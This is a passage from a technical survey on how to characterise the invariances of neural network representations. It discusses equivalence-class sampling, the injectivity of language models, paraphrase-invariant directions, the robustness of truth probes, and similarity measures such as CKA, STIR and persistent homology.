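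2. An invertible network t, which can run in either direction without losing information, receives u and the representation z = Φ(x). It computes v = t(u | z), a vector as long as u. Training makes v follow the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whatever z is, so that v contains only information missing from z.
3. To generate a new image, the analyst keeps z, draws a random v, runs t backwards and decodes the result: x′ = D(t⁻¹(v | z)).

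Apart from a constant, the training loss for t is the average of

½‖v‖² − log |det(∂v/∂u)|.

The first term pulls v towards zero. The second stops t from squeezing all its outputs into a single point, because the loss rises as t shrinks the space around each u. Neither the autoencoder nor the network under study changes during this stage.

In the circle example, z is the squared distance from the origin, so v mainly has to encode the angle. Drawing random values of v would give points all around the circle without tracing a path between them. The method can also reach separate pieces of a class, but a few samples will fall in the gap between pieces because a continuous invertible map cannot split a Gaussian into two parts.

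#### The generator's training data

If every training point came from the upper half of the plane, the samples would cover only the upper half of the circle, even though the function gives the same output on the lower half. Similarly, a generator trained on faces cannot reveal that a face-recognition network identifies some pattern of noise as a particular person.

Rombach and colleagues intend this restriction because they want only images that are likely under the autoencoder's training data. They explicitly exclude adversarial examples and other unnatural images. This is suitable for learning which ordinary photographs a network groups together.

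Some earlier inversion methods trained a network to reconstruct a single image from each representation, and the results often contained artefacts. Rombach and colleagues compared their samples with those of one such method for AlexNet, using a score that is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. At the last convolutional layer, the two methods scored similarly, at 23.6 and 25.2. At the output, where AlexNet has discarded much more information, the new method scored 27.4 and the older one 352.6.

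That score measures how natural the samples look, not whether they share the original's representation. The training loss doesn't measure this either, because it uses only the representations of real images. To find members of the equivalence class, an analyst could run each sample through Φ and reject any whose representation is too far from z.

#### Glasses, fur and the limits of sampling

Rombach and colleagues used the method to study FaceNet, a face-recognition network. They generated 250 samples for each of 100 faces at several layers. The samples varied more at deeper layers, including in the direction of the head, as one would hope in a network that identifies people from any angle. But at every layer, if the original face had glasses, so did the samples, which suggests that FaceNet treats glasses as part of a person's identity.

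This pattern alone could come from the training photographs. If most people in them either always or never wore glasses, the generator could predict glasses from identity and would keep them even if FaceNet's output did not depend on them. A second experiment makes this less likely. Rombach and colleagues trained another invertible network to separate attributes such as glasses, beard and smile, then changed one attribute at a time and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. Changing glasses or gender moved it particularly far, so FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put glasses on.

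The method also suggested that ResNet50 relies on texture. When the team gave the network patches of texture alone, samples based on its second-to-last layer showed complete objects of the matching class. Sketches produced realistic images when the samples were based on a version of the network trained on artistically restyled photographs. However, the generator has to produce a natural-looking image even if no natural image has the same representation as a patch. The objects may therefore be the closest images it could produce rather than true equivalents of the patches.

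An analyst could combine sampling with path-following by generating varied images, adjusting each one until its activations match the original's, and then following null directions from there. This would map the area around several points in a class, perhaps on different pieces. It would not show how many pieces were still missing, and for a network with thousands of inputs there is probably no practical way to count them.

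## In what sense do language models have invariances?

An image classifier gives the same scores to enormous numbers of images. A language model instead takes a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and its exact equivalence classes are about as small as they could be. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard language model almost surely gives every prompt its own internal state. "What is the official language of France?" and "Which language is officially recognized in France?" therefore have different representations, even if the model answers "French" to both.

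### Why different prompts get different states

The theorem is about decoder-only transformers, in which the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The representation is the activation vector at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite, and prompts have a maximum length.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point. The common activation functions GELU and SiLU qualify, but ReLU doesn't because of its kink. All 18 models in a survey by Nikolaou and colleagues meet this condition.
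- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

A variant of the circle function shows the idea of the proof. Let f(x, y) = ax² + by², where the weights a and b are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The points (1, 2) and (2, 1) have outputs a + 4b and 4a + b, which are equal only if a = b, and this has probability zero. But (1, 2) and (−1, 2) have the same output whatever the weights are. If a function is real-analytic, two inputs have the same output either for all weights or only for a set of weights with zero volume.

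One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, the weights can make the final state depend on that token alone. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weight settings that fail to separate at least one pair still have zero volume in total.

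Nikolaou and colleagues show that the chance of the weights landing in this bad set stays at zero during training. This is because a gradient step is also a real-analytic map that, except on a set of zero volume, bends and stretches the space of weights without flattening it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states. With a = 1 and b = 1.001, the outputs for (1, 2) and (2, 1) differ by only 0.003. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each state, so at 16 bits per number there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. Each token carries about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more prompts than states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish.

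#### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues measured how far apart states are in practice by running 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code through several models and comparing all 5 billion pairs. No two states came within 10⁻⁶ of each other, the threshold they set for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time. None of the resulting 343 billion pairs per model collided.

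The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end. The collision tests leave open whether some strange text has almost the same state as an ordinary question, like the metamers of image classifiers, where noise can match a photograph. Researchers find metamers by searching for them deliberately, and comparing two randomly chosen photographs would be unlikely to reveal one either.

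#### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own state, one can in principle recover the prompt from the state. The SIPIT algorithm does this using the activations at every position in one layer. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces them. It then fixes that token and moves on to the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials, and gradients help choose which tokens to try first.

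SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took 65 minutes. The last token's state should also be enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for doing so to future work.

### Tolerance, layer and purpose

The theorem covers only real prompts, although a model could process other vectors too. In GPT-2 Small, the embeddings of a 20-token prompt contain 15,360 numbers, while the last token's state contains 768. A continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one must send many points to the same point. The equivalence classes in embedding space are therefore large, but almost surely none contains two real prompts. Consistent with this, when Benfenati and colleagues followed null directions in BERT, nearly every point on the path fell between real tokens.

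Exact equality is therefore of little use for describing what a language model ignores. In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" every time, so the prompts are equivalent if we care only about the predicted word, but their states were all different. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.046 apart in the first layer and 6.2 apart in the last.

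With a tolerance of 0.1, some of these prompts would be equivalent in the first layer, but none would be in the last. A claim of invariance must therefore specify a tolerance and a layer. It must also specify a purpose, such as predicting the next word or preserving the meaning of a question, because otherwise there is no reason to prefer one tolerance over another.

### Separating wording from meaning

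*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) defines invariance in terms of meaning. Under this criterion, a text and its paraphrase should have nearly the same representation, and a text with a different meaning should have a clearly different one. The second requirement excludes a model that gives every text the same representation.

A paraphrase usually changes the activations in some directions, so they look for directions in which the criterion holds. They start from one text, the anchor, and let Δ be the change in the last token's activations when another text replaces it. For each direction v, they calculate

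λ(v) = [average of (v·Δ)² over texts with a different meaning] / [average of (v·Δ)² over paraphrases].

The directions with the highest λ form what they call the invariant subspace, where activations change with meaning but hardly at all with wording. They call the remaining directions nuisance directions. Unlike the null directions of earlier sections, nuisance directions can still affect the model's output.

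The data consist of 1,400 anchors, each with 20 paraphrases and 20 texts that differ in meaning. Half of the texts that differ in meaning change a detail, for example by asking about France's currency instead of its language, and the other half change the topic. Half of each anchor's texts are for finding the directions, and the other half are for testing them.

In the main test, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced one component of the anchor's activations with the same component from another text. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. These are the ranges across nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, for texts from the anchor's own group:

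| Component replaced | From a paraphrase | From a text with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.03–0.05 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Nuisance | 0.12–0.15 | 0.11–0.14 |

The invariant component behaves as intended, but swapping the nuisance component between paraphrases changes the output about three times as much as swapping the invariant one. Dasgupta and colleagues think the nuisance component retains some meaning. The output may also need to depend on wording, since a question and a statement with the same content call for different next words.

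#### A separate answer for each anchor

Dasgupta and colleagues estimate a separate invariant subspace for each anchor from ten paraphrases and ten texts with other meanings. In a space with thousands of dimensions, λ can be high for a direction simply because none of the ten paraphrases happened to vary along it. Ten texts can also define at most ten directions, so when the analysis uses 32, at least 22 of them don't reflect any observed change in meaning. However, the results were similar with 1, 10 and 32 directions, and the held-out texts offer some protection against chance patterns.

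The subspace around a question about France may still be of little use for understanding a question about sourdough bread. Dasgupta and colleagues describe their account as local and do not claim that a single projection works for all texts. The texts are also all synthetic and mostly short, so they cover only a small part of what a language model processes.

### Do the same directions work for many texts?

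Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, look for directions that different anchors share. They learn a dictionary of 256 directions, called atoms, for each of seven language models. Training rewards the dictionary for reconstructing the effect of a change in meaning from 32 atoms, and penalises it if paraphrases produce a response along any of them. A small network can make an atom stronger or weaker for a particular anchor but cannot change the atom's direction. The method resembles an SAE, except that it reconstructs the difference between two texts' activations rather than the activations themselves.

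Ahtesham and Zhong measure selectivity as the atoms' squared response to a change in meaning divided by their average squared response to paraphrases of the same anchor. A ratio above 1 means the atoms respond more to meaning than to wording. The shared atoms scored between 1.05 and 2.05, and adjusting their strengths for each anchor raised the range to between 1.26 and 2.19. When the dictionary was trained only to reconstruct, as an SAE is, it scored below 1 for six of the seven models. Some of the selectivity carried over to anchors absent from training, where the shared atoms scored between 0.96 and 1.76.

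The scores behind the averages differ widely by kind of change. In the four models with published details, adding or removing a negation scored between 1.7 and 4.8, but replacing one thing with another scored only 0.49 to 0.58, and changing an attribute scored 0.60 to 0.83. The atoms typically respond less when "Describe the conservation of dolphins" becomes a request about whales than when it is rephrased. For these common changes, the atoms fail the criterion that paraphrases should be closer together than texts with different meanings.

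The atoms also leave about half of the squared length of a typical meaning change unexplained. Ahtesham and Zhong used the atoms to match each paraphrase to its original among 1,400 anchors. The match was correct 29% to 46% of the time, compared with 20% to 29% for the same number of directions chosen by principal component analysis. The atoms' accuracy is far above chance but too low to determine which texts a model treats as equivalent.

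Shared atoms make the account more global because the same directions apply to many anchors. But their coordinates still describe steps from one anchor, and their strengths can depend on where the step starts. A list of these steps does not show which distant texts have similar representations.

### Is there a direction for truth?

Researchers often train a classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The weights of a linear probe give a direction in activation space, which people may interpret as the model's representation of truth. Such a direction should give the same reading when a statement has a typo or an unusual word order. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes perform after such changes.

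They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating them, and translating them into French or Spanish. They used ten models, four datasets and three kinds of probe: a linear classifier, a small neural network, and a prompt that asks the model whether the statement is correct. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

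On simple, unaltered statements, all three probes scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores generally fell as the text became more surprising to the model, which Haller and colleagues measured by its perplexity. They summarised each decline by the slope of a line through the results. The table gives some of the slopes for the neural-network probe, on simple true-or-false statements and on the exam questions of a benchmark called MMLU:

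| Model | Simple statements | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

The slopes are better for comparing models than for judging the size of the decline. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1. A flat slope doesn't necessarily indicate robustness, because a probe that starts low has little room to fall. For this reason, Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B, whose probe started at only 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. Even so, some of the Gemma slopes are so flat that the claim that truth representations degrade in every model looks too strong.

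#### What the decline implies

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered dataset, and even the probe trained on misspelled statements was worse at separating true from false. The decline is therefore not only due to probes being tested on a style of text they weren't trained on. A direction learned from clean text is unlikely to do better on misspelled text than a direction trained for it, so the results make it less likely that one fixed truth direction will work everywhere.

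Negation is an exception because it had no effect on the two probes that read activations. But a retrained probe can reverse its direction if that works better on negated statements, so the result shows only that truth remains readable after negation, which may require a different direction. Haller and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones.

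The injectivity theorem implies that the last token's state still identifies the altered statement almost surely, so the decline does not come from losing information about the statement. Instead, a simple probe has more trouble telling true statements from false ones. Some of this difficulty may come from the tests themselves, since a typo can change a date or a name and machine translation can introduce errors. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements, and truth might be easier to read from another layer when the text is unusual.

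The decline was about as steep for exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly as for the full set. A correct answer to the standard wording is therefore weak evidence that a truth probe will still work when the wording changes.

### Do two models ignore the same changes?

*Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (Rawal and Toneva, 2024) compares the invariances of two models through their outputs. Suppose a model that moderates social media classifies "This game is a killer" as inoffensive, both as written and with "slayer" in place of "killer". A stricter model for children's content might classify both versions as offensive. The two models assign different labels, but they share an invariance to the synonym because neither model's label changes when the word is replaced.

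To find such cases, Rawal and Toneva choose a reference model and search for the synonyms, or the swaps of letters within words, that change its output probabilities least. They then test a target model on the same edits, using two measures:

- **Hard-SCoPE** is the share of edits that leave the target's predicted label unchanged, among those that leave the reference's label unchanged.
- **Soft-SCoPE** gives each such edit a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is higher when the edit changes the two models' output probabilities in similar ways.

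They applied both measures to models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was only 3.5 percentage points less accurate than BERT. It shared most of BERT's invariances to synonyms but noticeably fewer of those to typos. Among five sizes of BERT, the larger models tended to share the invariances of the smaller ones, but not the other way round. They found the same pattern when comparing GPT-2 with OpenAI's InstructGPT models on 100 reviews. Two InstructGPT models were both 94% accurate but clearly differed in how much they shared GPT-2's invariances.

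A model can score highly on both measures without resembling the reference. A classifier that always outputs "positive" with the same probability never changes its label, so its Hard-SCoPE is 1. Its Soft-SCoPE is also close to 1, because the search selects edits that barely change the reference's probabilities. Larger models may therefore share more invariances simply because synonyms and typos affect them less. Rawal and Toneva also measure only outputs, so two models with a perfect score could still have very different internal equivalence classes.

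### Does the architecture require invariant directions?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that transformers have to represent many features along directions that stay the same in every context. The argument starts from the architecture. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the same weights apply at every position. Attention heads pass information along through linear maps, and another linear map turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

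They then make two assumptions about a feature f, such as whether a text refers to France. The feature must occur in more than one context, and a single linear readout must recover it in all of them:

w·h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the activation vector, w is a fixed direction and g assigns a number to each value of the feature. If f has the same value in two contexts, w·h(c) must be the same in both, so their activation vectors can differ only at right angles to w. The information that the readout uses therefore always lies along w.

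This invariance belongs to the readout, not to the whole representation, which can still vary within the readout's null space.

The proof is correct, but its assumption that one readout works in every context already contains most of the conclusion. The architecture doesn't guarantee such a readout for any particular concept. Transformers also have nonlinear parts. Attention scores multiply two vectors together, which is how Claude 3.5 Haiku compares its position with the line width when it predicts line breaks.

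#### Tests of the argument

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of its last linear map. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. A nonlinear output therefore allows arrangements that a linear readout cannot use. This makes it plausible that the usual linear output encourages linear structure, though the evidence comes from one small arithmetic task.

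Saurez and colleagues also predict that the word "France" supplies the direction for the France feature. If so, its activations should resemble those for "the country of the Eiffel Tower" more than those for descriptions of other countries. They tested this in Llama 3 8B with countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. Depending on the category, the prediction held on average in 86% to 98% of attention heads. This is good evidence that a name and a description share some structure. Their assumption that a readout works in every context is much stronger, and the result doesn't establish it, because similarity can be higher on average even when there are many exceptions.

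#### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The theorem and the truth-probe results are compatible because the theorem applies only to features that one linear readout recovers in every context. Haller and colleagues found that truth becomes harder to recover when the wording is unusual, so truth probably doesn't meet that condition when the contexts include misspelled and translated statements.

Saurez and colleagues conclude more broadly that models use the same direction for a feature whatever its surface form. The truth probes are evidence against this for several Llama and OLMo models. SAE features that change when someone only reformats a prompt are also evidence against it. "France" may well have a more stable direction than truth does, since recognising a reference to a country is simpler than checking a fact.

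One could test this directly by training a linear probe on clean statements, freezing it, and comparing its outputs before and after each alteration with those of a retrained probe. If only the frozen probe failed, truth would still be linearly readable, but along a different direction. If both failed, as existing results suggest they would on heavily altered text, that layer may have no good linear direction for truth.

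## Can comparing whole representations supply the global view?

A feature describes one part of a representation, and a heatmap describes the surroundings of one input. Another approach is to run many inputs through a network and record how far apart the network places each pair. Neuroscientists developed this approach to compare brains with computational models. A model's neurons have no obvious counterparts among brain cells, but researchers can show both systems the same pictures and compare which ones each treats as similar. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) gave the method its name, usually shortened to RSA.

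### From distances to one score

Suppose the inputs are four compass directions: east (1, 0), north (0, 1), west (−1, 0) and south (0, −1). A layer has four neurons, which prefer northeast, northwest, southwest and southeast. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. East gives the activations (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71), and north gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). These are the distances between the four activation vectors:

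| | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| North | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| West | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix shows that the layer represents east and north differently, although the northeast neuron has the same value for both and on its own suggests otherwise. The matrix also shows that each direction is closer to its two neighbours than to its opposite. A list of neuron labels doesn't include these relations. A matrix for the days of the week would show their cycle in the same way.

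The matrix also shows invariance directly. A zero off the diagonal means that two inputs have the same representation, so the zeros give the equivalence classes within the sample.

To compare two networks, RSA correlates the distances in one matrix with those in the other, usually by rank. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks, uses dot products instead of distances. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. Then

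CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables, one for each network, that list the dot product of every pair of inputs. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

CKA doesn't change when the neurons' activations are rotated or reordered, but some other invertible linear maps do change it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index unchanged by every invertible linear map would give the same score to all representations whose activation vectors are linearly independent, which is possible whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. An invertible map never changes which inputs share a representation, so a CKA below 1 doesn't prove that two networks group inputs differently.

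A high CKA score doesn't prove that two networks group inputs alike. If two networks were identical except that one gave a photograph of a cup and a photograph of a bowl the same representation, their CKA over 1,000 photographs would hardly change. Conversely, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that moving one input's activations far from the rest can push CKA almost to zero, even though the network still represents every input differently.

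### The inputs outside the sample

Even a CKA score of 1 applies only to the inputs in the sample. For example, the circle function x² + y² and x² have identical outputs on any set of points with y = 0, so their CKA on those points is 1. But the circle function groups (0, 1) with (1, 0), while x² groups (0, 1) with (0, 0). Metamers reveal the same kind of disagreement between image classifiers.

The choice of sample can affect a comparison of representations more than the difference under study does. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic layout of vowels in 15 languages. Pretrained speech and audio models matched this layout better than simple spectral measurements did, by 0.0545. Switching to a different set of the same number of vowels changed that gap by 0.146 on average. Such choices changed the ranking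 of languages but not the ranking of models.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses a separate problem caused by small samples. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so any two tables of their dot products look alike. With 100 inputs and 10,000 random, unrelated neurons in each network, the standard CKA estimate is about 0.99.

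*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two language models may have a high similarity score on ordinary text because both respond to meaning, or merely because similar sentences share words. Altering the sentences helps to separate these explanations.

### STIR: testing one network on another's invariances

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, argue that a fixed set of activations cannot reveal an invariance, because an invariance concerns what happens when someone changes the input. Their measure, STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations), therefore creates new inputs. For a reference network m₁ and a target network m₂, it has three steps:

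1. Take a batch of images X.
2. For each image, start from random noise and search for an input that m₁ represents almost identically, as in a metamer experiment. Call the new batch X′.
3. Run both batches through m₂ and calculate CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′)).

The result, averaged over several batches, is STIR(m₂ | m₁). Swapping the networks can change it, since shared invariance can be one-way.

In the main experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and compared their second-to-last layers on 1,000 images:

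| Training of the two networks | CKA | STIR in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 |
| Both adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 |
| One of each, standard network as reference | 0.536 | 0.405 |
| One of each, adversarially trained network as reference | 0.536 | 0.509 |

The two standard networks have a slightly higher CKA similarity score than the two adversarially trained ones, but a much lower STIR score. The networks' predictions support the STIR ranking. On the new inputs, the two standard networks gave the same label 52% of the time in one direction and 35% in the other, compared with about 90% for the adversarially trained pair.

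Adversarial training doesn't lead all networks to the same invariances, though. When Nanda and colleagues used three different robust training methods, the networks were about equally robust, but most pairs shared only a moderate amount of invariance. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that robust networks trained on ImageNet have similar representations, but that this similarity does not carry over to other datasets.

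STIR solves only part of the sampling problem, because each search returns one input from a huge set. When Nanda and colleagues also optimized the search to push m₂'s activations away from the original's, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the adversarially trained one. They set this version aside because it hardly distinguishes between networks. But it is more relevant to a claim about every input, because it shows that even the closest pair differs greatly on some inputs.

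Because STIR uses CKA, its score would also be a perfect 1 if changing each input from x to x′ flipped the signs of all m₂'s activations, even though m₂ would not be invariant to the change at all. Measuring the distance between m₂(x) and m₂(x′) directly would avoid this problem.

#### Connecting two networks

Two networks could also share invariances without having interchangeable representations. They could group inputs identically but arrange the groups so differently that the later layers of one could not use the activations of the other. Model stitching tests interchangeability by connecting the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trainable layer. But networks that rely on different clues can still pass this test.

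Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) combine the two ideas in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They train the connecting layer on inputs that the first network represents almost exactly like real images, using the second network's responses to those inputs as targets. They then test the combined network on real images. If the second network responds differently to the two kinds of input, the connecting layer learns the wrong translation and the test reveals the error. By this measure, robust and standard networks were less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

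### Symmetries of the weights

The word "symmetry" can refer to a network's inputs or to its weights. The invariances discussed so far concern changes to the input while the weights stay fixed. Let f_θ be the function that a network computes with weights θ. A weight symmetry s instead changes the weights and leaves the whole function as it was:

f_{s·θ}(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change the network's output. In a ReLU network, neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. Even a network that gives every input a different output has these symmetries, so they are not evidence that a network ignores any differences between inputs. CKA's invariance to rotation applies to rotations of the activations, so it does not show whether a network recognises a tilted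 cup.

Some weight symmetries do change which inputs share a hidden representation. If we add a neuron that responds to an image's background and give it outgoing weights of zero, inputs that used to share a representation may now have different ones, although the network's output stays the same.

#### The same function with a different similarity matrix

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses weight symmetries to show how loosely a network's function constrains its similarity matrix. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but changes the hidden activations to QW₁x.

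A rotation Q preserves all the distances, but other choices of Q can change them. Suppose a hidden layer stores the coordinates of the four compass directions. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 increases the distance between east and west from 2 to 20. North and south stay 2 apart, so they now look almost alike by comparison. The network's output and the hidden layer's equivalence classes do not change.

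Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a linear network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also altered a ReLU network trained on MNIST so that its activations for 1,024 digits formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

Trained networks may be less arbitrary than these constructions. Braun and colleagues proved that a linear network's similarity matrix is unique if the sum of its squared weights is as small as possible, or if the network is as robust as possible to random weight noise scaled appropriately for each layer. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs guarantees a unique matrix. Ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights, which could explain why separately trained networks often have similar matrices. Their agreement would then reflect how they were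 trained as well as what they compute.

Experiments with language models show that the similarity of two models' representations, as measured by CKA, does not reliably indicate whether their outputs are similar. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with one another still produced very similar outputs. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) restored a corrupted language model's activations until their CKA with the original model's was about 0.99. The corrupted model's predictions stayed almost useless, and they recovered only when Han trained it to match the original's outputs.

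### When the inputs themselves are symmetrical

The compass example can mislead a similarity analysis even without stretching. If we turn the four neurons' preferred directions by 45°, to east, north, west and south, each input activates exactly one neuron. All six distances are then 1.41, so the matrix shows four unrelated items instead of the ring it showed before. The CKA between the two layers is 0.82, and RSA's correlation is undefined because the new distances don't vary.

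Yet both layers support the same function. Subtracting the west neuron's activation from the east neuron's gives x, and subtracting south from north gives y. Similar subtractions in the original layer give two diagonal coordinates, which the next layer can turn back into x and y. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, use this construction to show that a symmetry in the inputs can make equivalent networks look different. They prove that the matrix for all possible inputs stays the same only if transforming the inputs rotates or reflects the activations. Here the transformation does neither, because the neurons cut off negative values.

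To test this on images, they trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The neurons' preferred angles differed from network to network. The further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. Reconstruction error had almost no relation to these angles.

The effect shrinks when many broadly tuned neurons cover the circle. In the idealised model, the variation in similarity falls from 0.5 with four neurons to about 0.1 with eight. But training sometimes aligned 15 neurons along only four directions, and the effect returned. The networks are equivalent only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If a task treats upright images differently, the difference in preferred angles may matter.

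### Clusters, loops and the HOLE method

Topological methods describe the overall shape of a set of activations. Persistent homology treats each activation vector as a point and connects points that are within a distance r of each other. As r grows, the points join into clusters, and loops or hollow spaces may appear and later fill in. The method records the values of r at which each of these structures appears and disappears. Structures that last over a wide range of r are less likely to be noise.

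For seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days connect at r = 0.87, merging the seven clusters into one and forming a loop. The loop lasts until r = 1.95, when every day connects directly to every other. It reveals the cycle without anyone having to find the right pair of features.

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) apply persistent homology to the layers of trained classifiers. They track only clusters, so the calculation is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly joins the two closest groups. In their main experiment, they ran 200 CIFAR-10 images through a vision transformer and measured homogeneity, the share of images in the largest cluster for their class. Homogeneity stayed near its minimum of 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. Over the same range, the number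 of clusters fell from about 199 to 33.

Compressing the network's weights to 8-bit integers lowered its accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The method can therefore detect changes in a layer's organisation even when accuracy changes little.

Cluster membership is weak evidence of invariance. A chain of short steps can connect two images whose activations are far apart, just as small tolerances could lead from a cup to a bowl. Athreya and Rosen also use the class labels to choose the distance that defines the clusters. A cluster of cats at that distance shows that the layer groups cats together, but it does not show whether the network is invariant to their pose, colour or background.

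Loops are equally ambiguous, because turning a picture through a full circle, moving a colour around the colour wheel and going through the days of the week can each produce one. If a network were completely invariant to rotation, all rotated copies of a picture would map to a single point and there would be no loop, just as if the sample had contained no rotated pictures. To find out which transformation is responsible, an analyst has to apply candidate transformations to the inputs and see how the activations move.

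## What would a full account of a representation's invariances contain?

Addition modulo 7 is simple enough to list every equivalence class. It works like a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, so 4 + 5 gives 2. The 49 possible pairs of inputs fall into seven classes of seven pairs, one class for each answer. For example, the class for 5 contains (2, 3), (4, 1), (0, 5) and four other pairs.

Changing only one number always changes the answer, so an explanation based on perturbing one input at a time shows no invariance. But adding a number to one input and subtracting it from the other leaves the answer the same. There are seven such changes, including adding zero, and they form a group whose orbits are exactly the seven classes.

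Now suppose that a neural network has learned this task. A full account of its invariances would need at least six components:

| Component | For a network that adds modulo 7 |
|---|---|
| Domain | The 49 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 6 |
| Equivalence relation, with a tolerance | Two pairs are equivalent if their output scores differ by at most ε |
| Law for the variation that remains | Adding 1 to either input moves the representation one step around a cycle of seven |
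| Mechanism | How the weights combine the inputs so that only their sum matters |
| Causal test | Exchanging activations between equivalent pairs leaves the answer the same |
| Bound on the unexplained part | The largest share of pairs on which the network could depart from the account |

### Domain and tolerance

A full account would state the domain of each invariance, because the same claim can be true of a network on one set of inputs and false on another. For instance, a language model almost surely maps different real prompts to different representations, but it does not do this for all points in embedding space. The modulo 7 network also receives its numbers as embedding vectors, so an account of the 49 pairs does not cover a vector halfway between those for 2 and 3.

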